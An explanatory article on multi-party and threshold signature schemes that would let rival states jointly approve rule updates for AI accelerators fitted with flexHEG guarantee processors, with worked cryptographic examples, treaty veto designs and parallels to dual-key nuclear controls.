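# Multi-party signatures for changing the rules on AI chips under treaties between rival states

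## How an AI chip accepts new rules, and why rival states would share the power to sign them

Under a multi-party signature scheme, an AI chip accepts new operating rules only after several parties, usually the member states of a treaty, have digitally signed them. Researchers proposed the scheme for a future in which governments agree to restrict some kinds of AI development but do not trust one another to comply. The chips would enforce the rules, and the signature requirement would determine who could change them once the chips were in use. No state has deployed such a scheme.

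### What the chips would enforce

AI accelerators are processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. Training one of the most capable models takes a great many accelerators working together, and only a few companies can make them. For these reasons, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) treats accelerators as a natural place to build in guarantees about AI development.

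A chip's policy is the set of rules it enforces on its own computations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a policy under which chips refuse to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation unless the model passes safety checks.

Even this rule is hard for a single accelerator to enforce, because it handles only a small part of any large training run. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system of receipts. A secure processor beside each accelerator records how many floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) went into each intermediate result, and sends that record with the result to the next chip. The processor there adds its own count, and this continues from the randomly initialised model to the finished one. If combining several results would push the total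 over the limit, the processor blocks the operation. A policy could also halt the run at some threshold until the model has gone through an automated test of its capabilities.

Later papers call this component the guarantee processor. It is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, with access to the data and instructions that pass in either direction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing it with the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone breaks in, sensors would trigger the erasure of the secret keys inside and, optionally, blow many microscopic fuses so that the accelerator never runs again. One reason Petrie and Aarne give for using a dedicated processor is that it can be small and simple enough for suspicious outsiders to audit, and its makers can publish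 the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. The whole package is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

AI chips have to accept new policies while they are in use. It would be much easier for the manufacturer to build a fixed limit into the silicon, since nobody would need the power to change it, but that limit would become outdated. Better algorithms let smaller training runs reach the same capabilities. Developers can also split a system into several networks that exchange little data, so that no single chip has evidence of the whole system, a loophole that Petrie and colleagues acknowledged in the interim report. The first version of any such software will also have bugs. Because the chips must accept updates, they need a way to tell a legitimate policy from a forged one.

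### How a device recognises a legitimate update

Ordinary electronics solve this with public-key signatures. The owner of a signature scheme generates a pair of mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Signing means feeding a file and the private key into a calculation that produces a short string, the signature. Anybody who has the file, the signature and the public key can then run a second calculation, which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Changing a single character in the file makes the check fail. Having the public key does not help a forger, because nobody knows a practical way to work back from it to the private one. (A large quantum computer might find a way for the most common schemes, and Petrie and Aarne would therefore prefer quantum-secure signatures.)

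A manufacturer uses this by storing its public key in each device during production. When it releases new firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, it signs the file with its private key. A device with Secure Boot checks the signature before running the firmware and rejects any file that fails. The check needs no internet connection, so it would still work if a technician carried the file by hand into an isolated data centre.

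Attackers with physical access have sometimes bypassed this check, most often by disturbing the chip's voltage at the instant of the comparison. Designers counter them by repeating the important steps. For a treaty, the larger weakness is that even a valid signature is evidence only of who approved a file, not of what it does. Whoever holds the private key can have the device run anything, and in nearly all commercial hardware only the manufacturer holds it.

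Unlike ordinary updates, policies in the flexHEG design expire after a set period (three months is the usual example), which the guarantee processor measures with its own clock. Otherwise, a chip owner could avoid a new policy by never installing it. When a policy expires, the chip stops working or falls back to a restrictive baseline ruleset until the owner installs a valid successor. This also lets the key-holder disable chips by not signing a new policy.

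### Two rivals and one key

Suppose states A and B agree not to train models above a certain size without safety checks, and both fill their data centres with chips that enforce the limit. A company in state A makes the chips and holds the only signing key, and A's government can force the company to use it.

A could sign a policy that hurts B in particular without naming it, for example by slowing down a type of chip or AI model that is common in B and rare elsewhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises this possibility for any group with a controlling share of the votes. A could also withhold the next update for B's chips. The policies in B's data centres would then expire within three months, and B would have to negotiate with its computers switched off.

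The remaining risk, which is harder to detect, is that A could sign a second policy without the limit and load it only in its own data centres, while B's chips kept enforcing the old one. Asking A to prove that it had not done this would not help much. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is easy to prove from the signature that somebody signed an update, but proving that nobody signed one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key.

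Giving the key to B would only swap the two states' positions. If A keeps the key and ignores B's objections, B can decline to buy the chips, and the limit then binds only A. B is more likely to do this if A already restricts chip exports to it. A neutral custodian could hold the key instead, but Petrie and colleagues, who start their 2025 overview from this idea, drop it almost immediately because they consider it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust with such authority. The remaining option is for the states to share the power to approve new rules.

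### Sharing the power to sign

Suppose states A and B each have a private key, and every chip stores both public keys and accepts new rules only if both states have signed them. A can no longer impose a rule on B's chips, or exempt its own, without B's consent. A can still threaten to shut down B's chips by refusing to sign a renewal, but the threat is weaker if one policy covers all the chips, because the policy would expire in A's data centres on the same day as in B's. However, a state that had secretly found a way to bypass the guarantee processor on its own chips could refuse every update and keep them running while its rival's chips shut down.

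A and B's rule is a 2-of-2 case of an m-of-n quorum, in which the chip stores the public keys of n signers and accepts a policy that carries valid signatures from any m of them. If a bloc of smaller states joined as a third signer, the parties could choose 2-of-3 instead, but A and B would each have to consider that the other two signers might approve a policy it opposes.

A quorum fails if too few signers are honest to stop a bad update, or if too few are willing to pass a good one. When m of n signers must approve an update, n − m + 1 refusals block it. That number is the same whether signers refuse in order to protect everybody or to extract a concession, because the signature check cannot detect motives. Blocking an update takes three refusals under a 3-of-5 rule, two under 4-of-5, and one under 5-of-5. Raising m therefore makes a harmful policy harder to push through and a necessary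 one easier to hold up.

If m of n signers must approve an update, any n − m + 1 of them can block it. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so the only way to raise both is to add signers. There are few rival great powers, and although smaller states could join, they often vote with a patron. Two signers who always act together effectively count as one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that when decisions must be unanimous, adding members also slows agreement and lets the most risk-tolerant member set the level of caution for everyone.

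### How far the proposal has come

The flexHEG concept comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of speculative research. *Memo* (2024), from August of that year, already includes shared signing, but only in one line of a list of components, which describes compliance firmware that several parties renew together through periodic broadcast updates. It also suggests that a concentrated research effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In the interim report, which followed the same month, Petrie and colleagues made the quorum part of the basic design, partly to address the fear that compulsory updates would let some authority force ever more restrictive rules on chip owners. As another safeguard, they included a minimal baseline ruleset to which a chip could always return.

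The fullest version is a three-part report that ARIA commissioned, published in April 2025. Part I gives an overview, Part II covers the engineering and Part III covers the treaties. An appendix to Part III describes the signing rules in more detail than the earlier documents and differs from them on a central point. In its basic configuration, a new policy needs signatures from every member of a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers. If they cannot agree on a new policy, a smaller fraction of them can extend the current one.

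The hardware is much less developed than the written proposals. In 2024 a proof of concept was in progress, built from off-the-shelf parts at a cost below $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. It was meant to give other researchers a starting point, not to satisfy all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that works from fine-grained measurements of an accelerator's power consumption. A related project described in the Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* uses secure enclaves, protected regions inside ordinary Intel processors, to let parties with different interests cooperate on agreed terms. Its developers describe it as "not necessarily deployable as is". *AI Standards for Global Impact*, published by the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, calls flexHEG a "research concept", and *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based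 Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, calls for a publicly backed research programme to develop this kind of technology.

The schedule is a problem even under optimistic assumptions. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. But they roughly estimate that a manufacturer designing guarantee processors into new accelerators would need 3.7 to 7.9 years from starting work until the new chips had replaced the old ones in frontier development. A manufacturer that had started in April 2025 would reach that point around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Retrofitting existing machines might take two to four years if the integration went smoothly, but it would be less secure.

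The diplomacy is at an early stage too. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. These talks could one day produce rules for chips, but they are still a long way from a treaty that does so.

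### Who should hold the keys

People who take the idea seriously hold four main positions on who should be able to sign. Some would require the signature of every major power, arguing that these states would never accept less. Others prefer a supermajority, so that no single government can block changes for the rest. A third option is to leave the key with one state or with the manufacturer, as the industry does now, and rely on other means to keep the holder in check. A fourth is to give nobody the power to force new rules onto a chip. Owners would prove to each other what their chips have been doing, or install only the updates they want, and other states would respond to violations by ordinary political means.

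These positions differ on practical questions, such as what should happen to the world's AI chips if a party refuses to sign, and whether governments can protect their keys for decades against theft, loss and misuse by their own officials. Treaties also outlast the governments and alliances that made them, so the parties would need a way to replace a signer without letting the remaining ones seize control, and a way to stop a chip from going back to an old policy whose signatures are still valid.

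## Checking several states' signatures on a chip

Each chip must check that enough signers have approved a new policy. There are two ways to build this check. With a signature list, each state signs the policy with its own private key, and the chip checks the signatures one at a time and counts them. With a threshold signature, the states hold shares of a single private key and use them to produce one joint signature, which the chip checks once. Either method can enforce a 3-of-5 rule, but they require states that distrust each other to do quite different things.

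### Counting separate signatures

Petrie and Aarne describe the signature list in a short piece of pseudocode. The chip stores the number of signatures it requires and a table of authorised signers, with a name and a public key for each. It receives the new firmware file with some signatures, each labelled with a signer's name.

The chip first computes a SHA-256 hash of the file, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then goes through the signatures in turn, skipping any whose name is missing from the table. It also skips any signer it has already counted, so a state cannot vote twice. For each remaining signature, it looks up the signer's public key and checks the signature against the fingerprint. If the check succeeds, the chip adds the name to its set of valid signers. It accepts the update as soon as the set holds m names, and rejects the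 update if the signatures run out first.

Suppose states A to E share a 3-of-5 rule and someone submits a new policy with six signatures. The chip counts A's signature, then skips a duplicate of it and a signature from state F, which is not in the table. B's signature fails because B signed an earlier draft, which has a different fingerprint. C's and D's signatures are valid, which brings the count to three, so the chip accepts the policy. Without D's signature, the count would have been two and the chip would have kept its old policy.

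If a saboteur attaches a forged signature in B's name, the chip ignores it and still counts B's real signature. The table is the weak point because the pseudocode tells signers apart by name. If someone entered the same public key under two names, its holder would have two votes, so the states would want to inspect the table before the chips left the factory. The pseudocode also doesn't check whether a policy is older than the current one, which a real chip would need to do.

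The chip only compares m with its count, so m can vary by type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a parameter within a fixed range. Both rules would use the same keys. A rule that treats signers unequally, such as "A and B, plus any one of the other three", would take only a few more lines of code.

### Splitting one key into shares

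A threshold signature builds on secret sharing, a technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It uses the fact that at least two points are needed to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three signers should be able to recover it. A random slope, say 3, gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Signer 1 receives f(1) = 8. Signer 2 receives f(2) = 11, which becomes 0. Signer 3 receives f(3) = 14, which becomes 3.

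Signers 1 and 3 can recover the secret by multiplying each of their shares by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which signers are taking part. Signer 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1), or 3/2, and signer 3's is 1/(1 − 3), or −1/2. Modulo 11, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The weights are therefore 18, which becomes 7, and −6, which becomes 5. The shares are 8 and 3, so the sum is 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71. Dividing 71 by 11 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the secret.

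Signer 1 can't learn anything about the secret from its share of 8 alone. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, if it were 1, the slope would be 7, and so on. Every possible secret fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. For a higher threshold m, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes m points to determine. Real keys replace the modulus 11 with a number about 77 digits long.

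### Making a key that nobody has seen

The dealer who draws the line knows the secret, so rival states would again need a neutral custodian, even if only for a minute. Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having every signer draw its own line.

Let A, B and C be signers 1, 2 and 3, with all arithmetic done modulo 11. A chooses the line 2 + x, B chooses 6 + 4x and C chooses 8 + 9x, and each keeps its line secret. Each then evaluates its line at 1, 2 and 3, privately sends the other two signers their values, and keeps its own. A now has 3 from its own line, 10 from B's and 6 from C's, which add up to 19, or 8 modulo 11. B has 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, which becomes 0, and C has 5 + 7 + 2 = 14, which becomes 3.

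These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 16 + 14x, which is 5 + 3x modulo 11. The private key is 5, but nobody has ever written it down. A knows the 2 it contributed but has only one point on each of the other lines, which is not enough to find B's 6 or C's 8.

A dishonest state could try to sabotage the key setup by sending the others inconsistent values. To prevent that, each state also publishes its line in a scrambled form that the others can test their values against but cannot unscramble. A dishonest state could also wait for everyone else's contribution and then choose one that cancels them out, leaving it in sole control of the key. Each state therefore has to prove that it knows the constant in its own line. The scrambled constants add up to the public key, which the manufacturer stores in the chips.

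### Signing without rebuilding the key

The states could sign by pooling their shares of the key, but whoever combined the shares would then have the whole key. FROST, a protocol that the Internet Research Task Force published in 2024 as RFC 9591, lets them sign without pooling their shares.

FROST uses elliptic curves, on which multiplying a fixed public point G by a number k is easy, but today's computers cannot feasibly recover k from the result. Adding a·G and b·G gives the same point as (a + b)·G. If s is the private key, the public key is Y = s·G.

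In the first round, each participating signer i picks two random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, for this one signature, and publishes dᵢ·G and eᵢ·G. In the second round, everybody has the message and the full set of published points. Each signer computes a binding factor ρᵢ, which is a hash of its own number, the message and all those points. It also computes a point R, the sum of dᵢ·G + ρᵢeᵢ·G over all participants, and a challenge c, which is a hash of R, Y and the message. It then releases one number:

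zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + c·λᵢ·sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the signer's share and λᵢ is the weight from Shamir's scheme. Anyone, even an untrusted party, can add the responses to get z. The signature is the pair (R, z), and the chip accepts it if z·G = R + c·Y.

The check works because the weighted shares add up to s. In the toy example, suppose signers 1 and 3 have random parts (dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ) of 4 and 9, and the challenge is 6. Signer 1 releases 4 + 6 × 7 × 8 = 340, which is 10 modulo 11. Signer 3 releases 9 + 6 × 5 × 3 = 99, which is 0 modulo 11, so the total is 10. Someone who held the whole key would have computed 13 + 6 × 5 = 43, which is also 10 modulo 11. Neither signer learned the other's share, because each response includes a fresh random number and nobody added up the weighted shares without those random numbers.

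The binding factor ties each response to one message and one group of signers. Without it, an attacker who took part in many signing sessions at once could combine the honest signers' responses into a signature on a message they had never seen. Each signer must also use new random numbers every time, because reusing them eventually gives the others enough equations to solve for its share.

### What changes when the signers are rivals

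With a signature list, anybody who has the update and its signatures can see which states approved it. If a policy turns out to slow down B's chips, B knows which states to blame. If a thief uses C's key, the forged signature is listed as C's, so C can disown it and the other states know which key to replace.

A threshold signature does not record which states signed. FROST's output has the same form whether A, B and C signed or C, D and E did. During signing, participants can identify a signer who sends a bad response by checking it against a public value for that signer's share, but the evidence stays in their own logs. The signers could write their names into the policy before signing it, but a dishonest quorum could write in other names. Some newer schemes try to fix this. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes a scheme from the company Silence Laboratories with an extension that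 binds the quorum's identity to a signature in a standard format. This is the vendor's own account. Because the format is unchanged, ordinary verification would presumably accept the signature without checking who signed.

A signature list can also let each state choose its own algorithm, whereas all the holders of a threshold key have to use the same one. China has a national signature standard called SM2, and Russia has one in its GOST series. Both governments may be unwilling to let their votes depend on an algorithm standardised by an American agency, and Washington would probably feel the same about SM2. With a signature list, the chip could store the name of an algorithm beside each public key and run the matching check. This means more code for outsiders to audit, but someone who broke SM2 could forge only China's vote and would still need m − 1 others. Anyone who broke a threshold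 key's algorithm could forge the approval of the entire quorum. The signature list in Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode still has one common point of failure, because every state signs the same SHA-256 hash. The chip could also hash the file with a different function for states that prefer one.

Joint signing also requires the states' signing systems to exchange messages. With a signature list, state A can sign in January on a machine that has never had a network connection, and state B can sign in March. The order does not matter, and they can send their signatures by any route. Everybody can see whose signature is missing. FROST signers can do the first round in advance, but the second needs a fixed group, because the weights and binding factors depend on who is in it. If one signer drops out before responding, the rest have to start again with a new group. Every state's signing system also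 has to process input from its rivals, which gives those rivals something to attack.

A threshold signature makes it easier to replace a signer because the chips don't need an update. The current holders can give new shares of the same key to a different group, and the public key on the chips stays the same. However, nobody can prove that the former holders deleted their old shares, and m of them could still sign together. With a signature list, every chip needs an update to its table, but an updated chip no longer accepts the old key.

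### Signatures that resist quantum computers

FROST, SM2 and Russia's current GOST signature all rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Petrie and Aarne note that progress in AI could lead to such a computer sooner. An attacker could then forge signatures that chips still in use would accept. Chips retired before then are not at risk, but nobody knows when quantum computers will arrive. NIST, the American standards agency, plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, explain that this would not rule out hybrids, which combine an old and a new algorithm so that an attacker has to break both. A signature list could easily use hybrids, with each state signing once with its national algorithm and once with a quantum-resistant one.

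The main quantum-resistant option is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. Its keys and signatures are much larger than those of Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme. The table gives key and signature sizes in bytes for the three strengths of ML-DSA, and the totals for a chip that stores seven signers' keys and receives a signature from each.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Seven public keys | Seven signatures |
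|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 224 | 448 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 9,184 | 16,940 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 13,664 | 23,163 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 18,144 | 32,389 |

At the middle strength, the keys and signatures together come to about 37 kilobytes, which is very little for an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne want chips to pass along FLOP records with their data, and those records could reach 30 megabytes in a very large cluster, about 800 times as much. If tamper-proof memory is scarce, the chip can store the table of keys in cheaper memory, keep only a 32-byte hash of it in tamper-proof memory, and check the table against the hash.

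Speed is not a problem either. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues) reports that one ML-DSA-44 check took 0.03 milliseconds on a laptop, so seven would take about 0.2 milliseconds. Even if the guarantee processor were a thousand times slower, checking each policy would take it a fifth of a second, and it might do this once every three months.

### Why ML-DSA is hard to share

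A signature list can use ML-DSA unchanged because each state signs alone, but a joint ML-DSA signature is much harder to produce. The signing equation, z = y + c·s₁, resembles FROST's, where y is a fresh random vector, c is the challenge and s₁ is part of the private key. But the numbers in z have to be small, and those near the limit can reveal something about the key. The signer therefore discards any attempt that fails certain size checks and tries again, usually four or five times. A single signer can do this in private, but parties signing together have to agree to discard a response without any of them seeing it.

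Three designs now produce joint signatures that an ordinary ML-DSA check accepts. Celi and colleagues' scheme, also called Mithril, builds the key as the sum of many small secrets and gives each secret to several parties. In a 3-of-4 arrangement there are six secrets, one for each pair of parties. Any three parties hold all six between them, but any two lack the secret held by the other two. Each signer checks its own partial response and withholds it if the check fails. The scheme stays secure as long as the number of dishonest parties is smaller than the number required to sign, which is what a treaty would need.

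The amount of data the scheme's parties must send rises steeply with the number of parties, because the number of secrets does. The published settings stop at six parties, where producing one signature takes at most about a megabyte of messages per party on average. Celi and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at the threshold needing the most data would take about 6 megabytes per party for seven parties and 70 megabytes for eight. In their 6-of-6 test between machines in Taipei, Virginia, London and Seoul, one attempt took 0.66 seconds. Each attempt has at least an even chance of success. They stopped at six parties to keep messages small for uses such as cryptocurrency wallets and web servers. States that signed four policies a year could easily send 70 megabytes each per attempt, but somebody would first have to work out and test the settings for a larger group.

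*Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, carries out the ML-DSA calculation on Shamir shares, using general methods for computing on data that nobody sees in full. It works for any number of parties, though the preview submitted to NIST (Bienstock and colleagues, 2026) targets groups of up to about 64. With seven parties at ML-DSA's middle security level, a signing attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds of computation, plus network delays. The version with the fewest rounds requires 16 rounds of messages and about 0.65 megabytes per party, after a preparation phase of about 12 megabytes and at least 81 rounds.

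However, *Quorus* has a serious drawback for rivals, because it is secure only if a majority of the participating signers are honest. If seven states sign together, the scheme tolerates three dishonest ones, but any four could pool their shares, rebuild the key and sign without the others. The states therefore could not enforce a rule that all seven must sign. With only two signers, as in a treaty between two great powers, the scheme offers no protection, because even one dishonest signer is too many.

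The scheme in *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) needs only one or two rounds of messages after a preparation phase, for any number of parties. The two-round version again assumes an honest majority. The one-round version avoids that assumption by relying on a trusted enclave, a protected region inside a processor, so the states would have to agree on whose processor to trust. Both versions limit how often the parties can use a key. Kao and Chang prove that in any scheme of this type, where the signers' random numbers are added together, an observer can recover the key after roughly a billion signatures. For safety, they would retire each key after about 16,000. A treaty with four policies a year would take some four thousand years to reach that limit. A better reason for caution is that part of their security argument rests on a model of the best known attack rather than a proof, as they acknowledge.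 Both work for the company behind the scheme.

### NIST's call for threshold schemes

NIST is collecting proposals for threshold cryptography, and all three of these designs are among them. In the document that sets the terms, Brandão and Peralta ask for schemes whose output can replace that of an ordinary algorithm, so that a device can check the signature as it would any other. NIST aims to build up reference material for later recommendations and has not promised a standard.

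Teams first had to submit a short preview and give a talk. NIST lists 60 entries, including FROST, from three rounds of previews and talks, the last of which ended on 13 October 2026. The next step is to submit a full package with a specification, open-source code, test results and a statement on patents, followed by public analysis. NIST put off confirming the deadlines for the packages until after the third round. The Mithril and TALUS teams have both indicated that patents may apply to their schemes, which could matter to a state that wants to build its own signing equipment.

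States that wanted a joint, quantum-resistant signature by the end of the decade would have to choose among schemes that outside experts have only begun to examine, while states that used a signature list could rely on ordinary ML-DSA, a standard since 2024. None of the 60 entries is presented as a threshold version of SM2 or GOST.

### One vote per state, with the key split at home

This suggests that a signature list is the better choice for agreements between states. But the strongest argument for a threshold signature is that it may be the only option for existing hardware. The start-up code built into a chip usually checks one signature against one key, and nobody can rewrite it after production. A jointly held key could put such a chip under shared control without changing its design, provided the manufacturer stored the joint public key in it from the start. For chips already in use,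 the manufacturer could split its own private key among the states, but they would have to trust that it had kept no copy.

Some governments may also prefer to keep their votes secret. A small state that sided with one great power against another might not want its name on the policy. But secrecy also protects a state that approved a harmful policy, and in a small group the others would probably guess how each state voted.

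The objections to threshold signatures mostly disappear within a single state. A government could split its key between, for example, its defence ministry, its cyber security agency and its courts, so that any two of the three could sign. The chip would still check one public key and one signature for that state. The offices would all use the same national algorithm, they could meet in one room to sign, and the government would have its own records of who took part. It could later move a share from one ministry to another without its rivals' consent or an update to any chip. Celi and colleagues describe 2-of-2 and 2-of-3 as the usual requirements in industry, and a 2-of-3 signing attempt takes only about 16 kilobytes of messages per party.

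The method also works for a key that a state already has. It loses an estimated 7 to 12 bits of security, which makes signatures somewhat easier to forge, since each lost bit halves the attacker's work. A state that signs with SM2 or GOST would need a threshold scheme for that algorithm, or could settle for a hardware security module (HSM) that requires several officials' credentials before it signs.

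Other governments could not confirm any of this from outside, because the signature looks the same whether three offices share the key or one official holds all of it. To be sure of each other's arrangements, the states would have to let foreign observers watch the keys being made.

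## Requiring every major power to sign

A chip can check who signed a policy but not whether the policy is fair. This is the main reason to require every major power to sign each update, an option that Onni Aarne and James Petrie develop in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Any power can then read a proposed rule, work out whom it would hurt, and refuse to sign.

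### How the approver system works

In the basic configuration, every update needs the signatures of all the approvers, which are major states or blocs. The manufacturer stores their public keys in the guarantee processor when it assembles the device. Aarne and Petrie would start with policies that expire after perhaps one month instead of three, so that the approvers could fix early bugs quickly, and would lengthen the period as the software became more stable. Extending the current policy might need signatures from only a majority of the approvers.

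With three approvers and extension by majority, a new rule needs three signatures and an extension needs two. A single state can therefore block a rule change but cannot switch off everyone's chips.

Unanimity also protects each state's place in the system. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change how chips accept later updates, so the signers could use one to drop a member or lower the threshold. Three states could remove the other two under a 3-of-5 rule, but if every state must sign, a state can lose its veto only by signing the update that removes it.

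### Why a great power would insist on a veto

David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG offered a different protection against abuse. As Petrie and colleagues describe it, the ruleset on the chip would limit what future rulesets could contain, for example by ruling out any requirement that chips report to an authority. They concluded that important parts of this vision were probably not achievable in early versions. A ban on reporting is fairly concrete, but a great power would want a ban on rules that put it at a disadvantage, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could define those precisely enough for a chip to check. With a veto, the state concerned judges for itself whether a rule puts it at a disadvantage.

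A veto also gives each state a lasting say over how others use AI. A state that is strong militarily but falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its strength while it still has an advantage. If changing the rules on chips anywhere requires its signature, rivals that pull ahead cannot rewrite those rules without it. They could leave the agreement by making chips without the guarantee processor, but stockpiling them would take time, and the other states could respond. No single state has the whole supply chain for frontier chips today, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that a treaty could deliberately keep it that way.

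However, this veto lasts only as long as the chips are in use. Data centres replace their accelerators every few years, and the state's key must be installed in each new generation at the factory. A state that makes no chips still depends on the states that make them, and its veto mainly gives it warning and time to react.

The great powers would probably end up with vetoes even under majority voting, because each would bargain for enough votes to block a new rule. Aarne and Petrie focus on the approver system for this reason. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have similar vetoes.

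### What unanimity costs

If every major power must sign, the most risk-tolerant one decides how strict new rules can be. Suppose no limit on training runs exists yet, and state A wants a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, B wants 10²⁶ and C wants 10²⁷. C has no reason to sign anything below 10²⁷ unless the others offer it something in return. Each additional required signatory slows the talks and makes it more likely that at least one will be as risk-tolerant as C.

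Aarne and Petrie make this point about adding restrictions, but the opposite happens when the approvers want to relax one. If the treaty starts with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, A can keep it there if one other approver would rather extend the old policy than let it lapse. The states would therefore probably argue longer over the initial policy than over any later update.

The approvers also need unanimity to fix mistakes. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the update that closed the gap. Extending the current policy would not help the others, because the gap would remain. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states. An approver could agree in advance to sign security fixes, but the chip cannot enforce that promise.

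A complete set of signatures also does not guarantee that several governments have examined an update. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes how the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. The handlers were working from an out-of-date schedule, and the ground crew did not look through the glass portholes to see whether the warheads were real. Nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers that the driver called in, and the navigator did not look at the wing that carried the live missiles. Anderson concludes that people who share control rely on one another and slack off. Rival states have more reason than colleagues to check each other's work, but a state without many chip engineers might still sign because the others had.

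### One signature for many small states

Limiting the approvers to a few powerful states gives other states little reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as a single approver. Each chip would store one more public key, and the great powers could not change the rules without the bloc's consent.

They do not work out how the bloc would decide. If 40 small states all had to agree, any one of them could block an update for the whole world, and a great power would need to win over only one of them. If a majority were enough, it could approve a policy that hurt the rest, since no single member would have a veto. A small state might still prefer this to having no influence, especially if the great powers were likely to write the rules either way.

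The bloc could use a threshold signature, because its members may trust one another enough to make joint signing practical.

### Letting any approver halt frontier research

The extension rule is meant to stop one state from holding the AI industry hostage. But Aarne and Petrie also consider doing without it, an option they call "embracing veto power". If AI development could endanger everyone, perhaps it should happen only while all the major stakeholders consent, so that any one of them could stop it by refusing.

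The veto would be easier to accept if it did not affect computers that people depend on every day. Chips for AI research would need a current policy signed by every approver. Chips that only run existing models, including those in critical systems, would follow a permanent baseline ruleset that prevented their use for research. If C refused to sign in March, research chips everywhere would lock by the time their policies expired, while a hospital could keep using its existing model.

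The baseline ruleset could allow any computation on small clusters with limited network connections. It could also permanently allow approved workloads, such as running a model that the relevant authorities have found to be safe. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would be very difficult to build into early versions of flexHEG.

Research is also hard to separate from ordinary use. Aarne and Petrie note elsewhere that AI systems already appear to speed up the search for better algorithms. A state with many chips could use existing models as research assistants without training anything new. The baseline would have to limit this too, or the state with the most deployment chips would keep some of its lead during a halt.

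For a state that is behind, the veto would be useful mainly for bargaining. It could offer to keep signing if the leaders slowed down or shared their technology. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Withholding a signature would be a much less violent deterrent, and it might be more credible because a government could do it without risking a war.

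### Dual-key nuclear weapons

States have shared control of nuclear missiles before. In August 1958 the United States began deploying 60 Thor missiles, which could carry a nuclear warhead up to 2,300 miles, to bases in Britain. Royal Air Force crews manned the missiles and Americans maintained the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*. Washington had wanted its own servicemen to run the sites, but this was politically awkward for the British government. The McMahon Act, the American law on atomic energy, required the warheads to stay under American control. Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* describes this division of labour.

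Britain and the United States each had a physical key. The British key launched the missile and the American key armed its warhead, so a nuclear strike took both. This was a 2-of-2 quorum between states, and technically it needed little more than two locks and two officers. American missile silos also have a two-man rule, and President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the keys there are too far apart for one person to turn both, but both officers answer to the same government.

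The Thor keys were on the same base, so one side could in principle have overpowered the other's officer and taken his key. A chip quorum is harder to defeat this way because each state can keep its private key at home.

Elsewhere in Europe, American control was sometimes nearly symbolic. Anderson quotes a report to President Kennedy about armed aircraft in Germany and Turkey, with foreign pilots in the cockpit and a lone 18-year-old American sentry on the runway. When an inspector asked the sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot tried to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and the inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

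President Kennedy ordered technical controls for the roughly 7,000 American nuclear weapons then with NATO commands. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, led the group that developed the first permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon. In Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons*, he says its purpose was to separate possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. A guarantee processor would do much the same for an AI chip in a foreign data centre. But only the United States held the deciding code for its locks. An ally could refuse to fly the aircraft but could not unlock the weapon, so the arrangement is closer to a single manufacturer's key than to a quorum.

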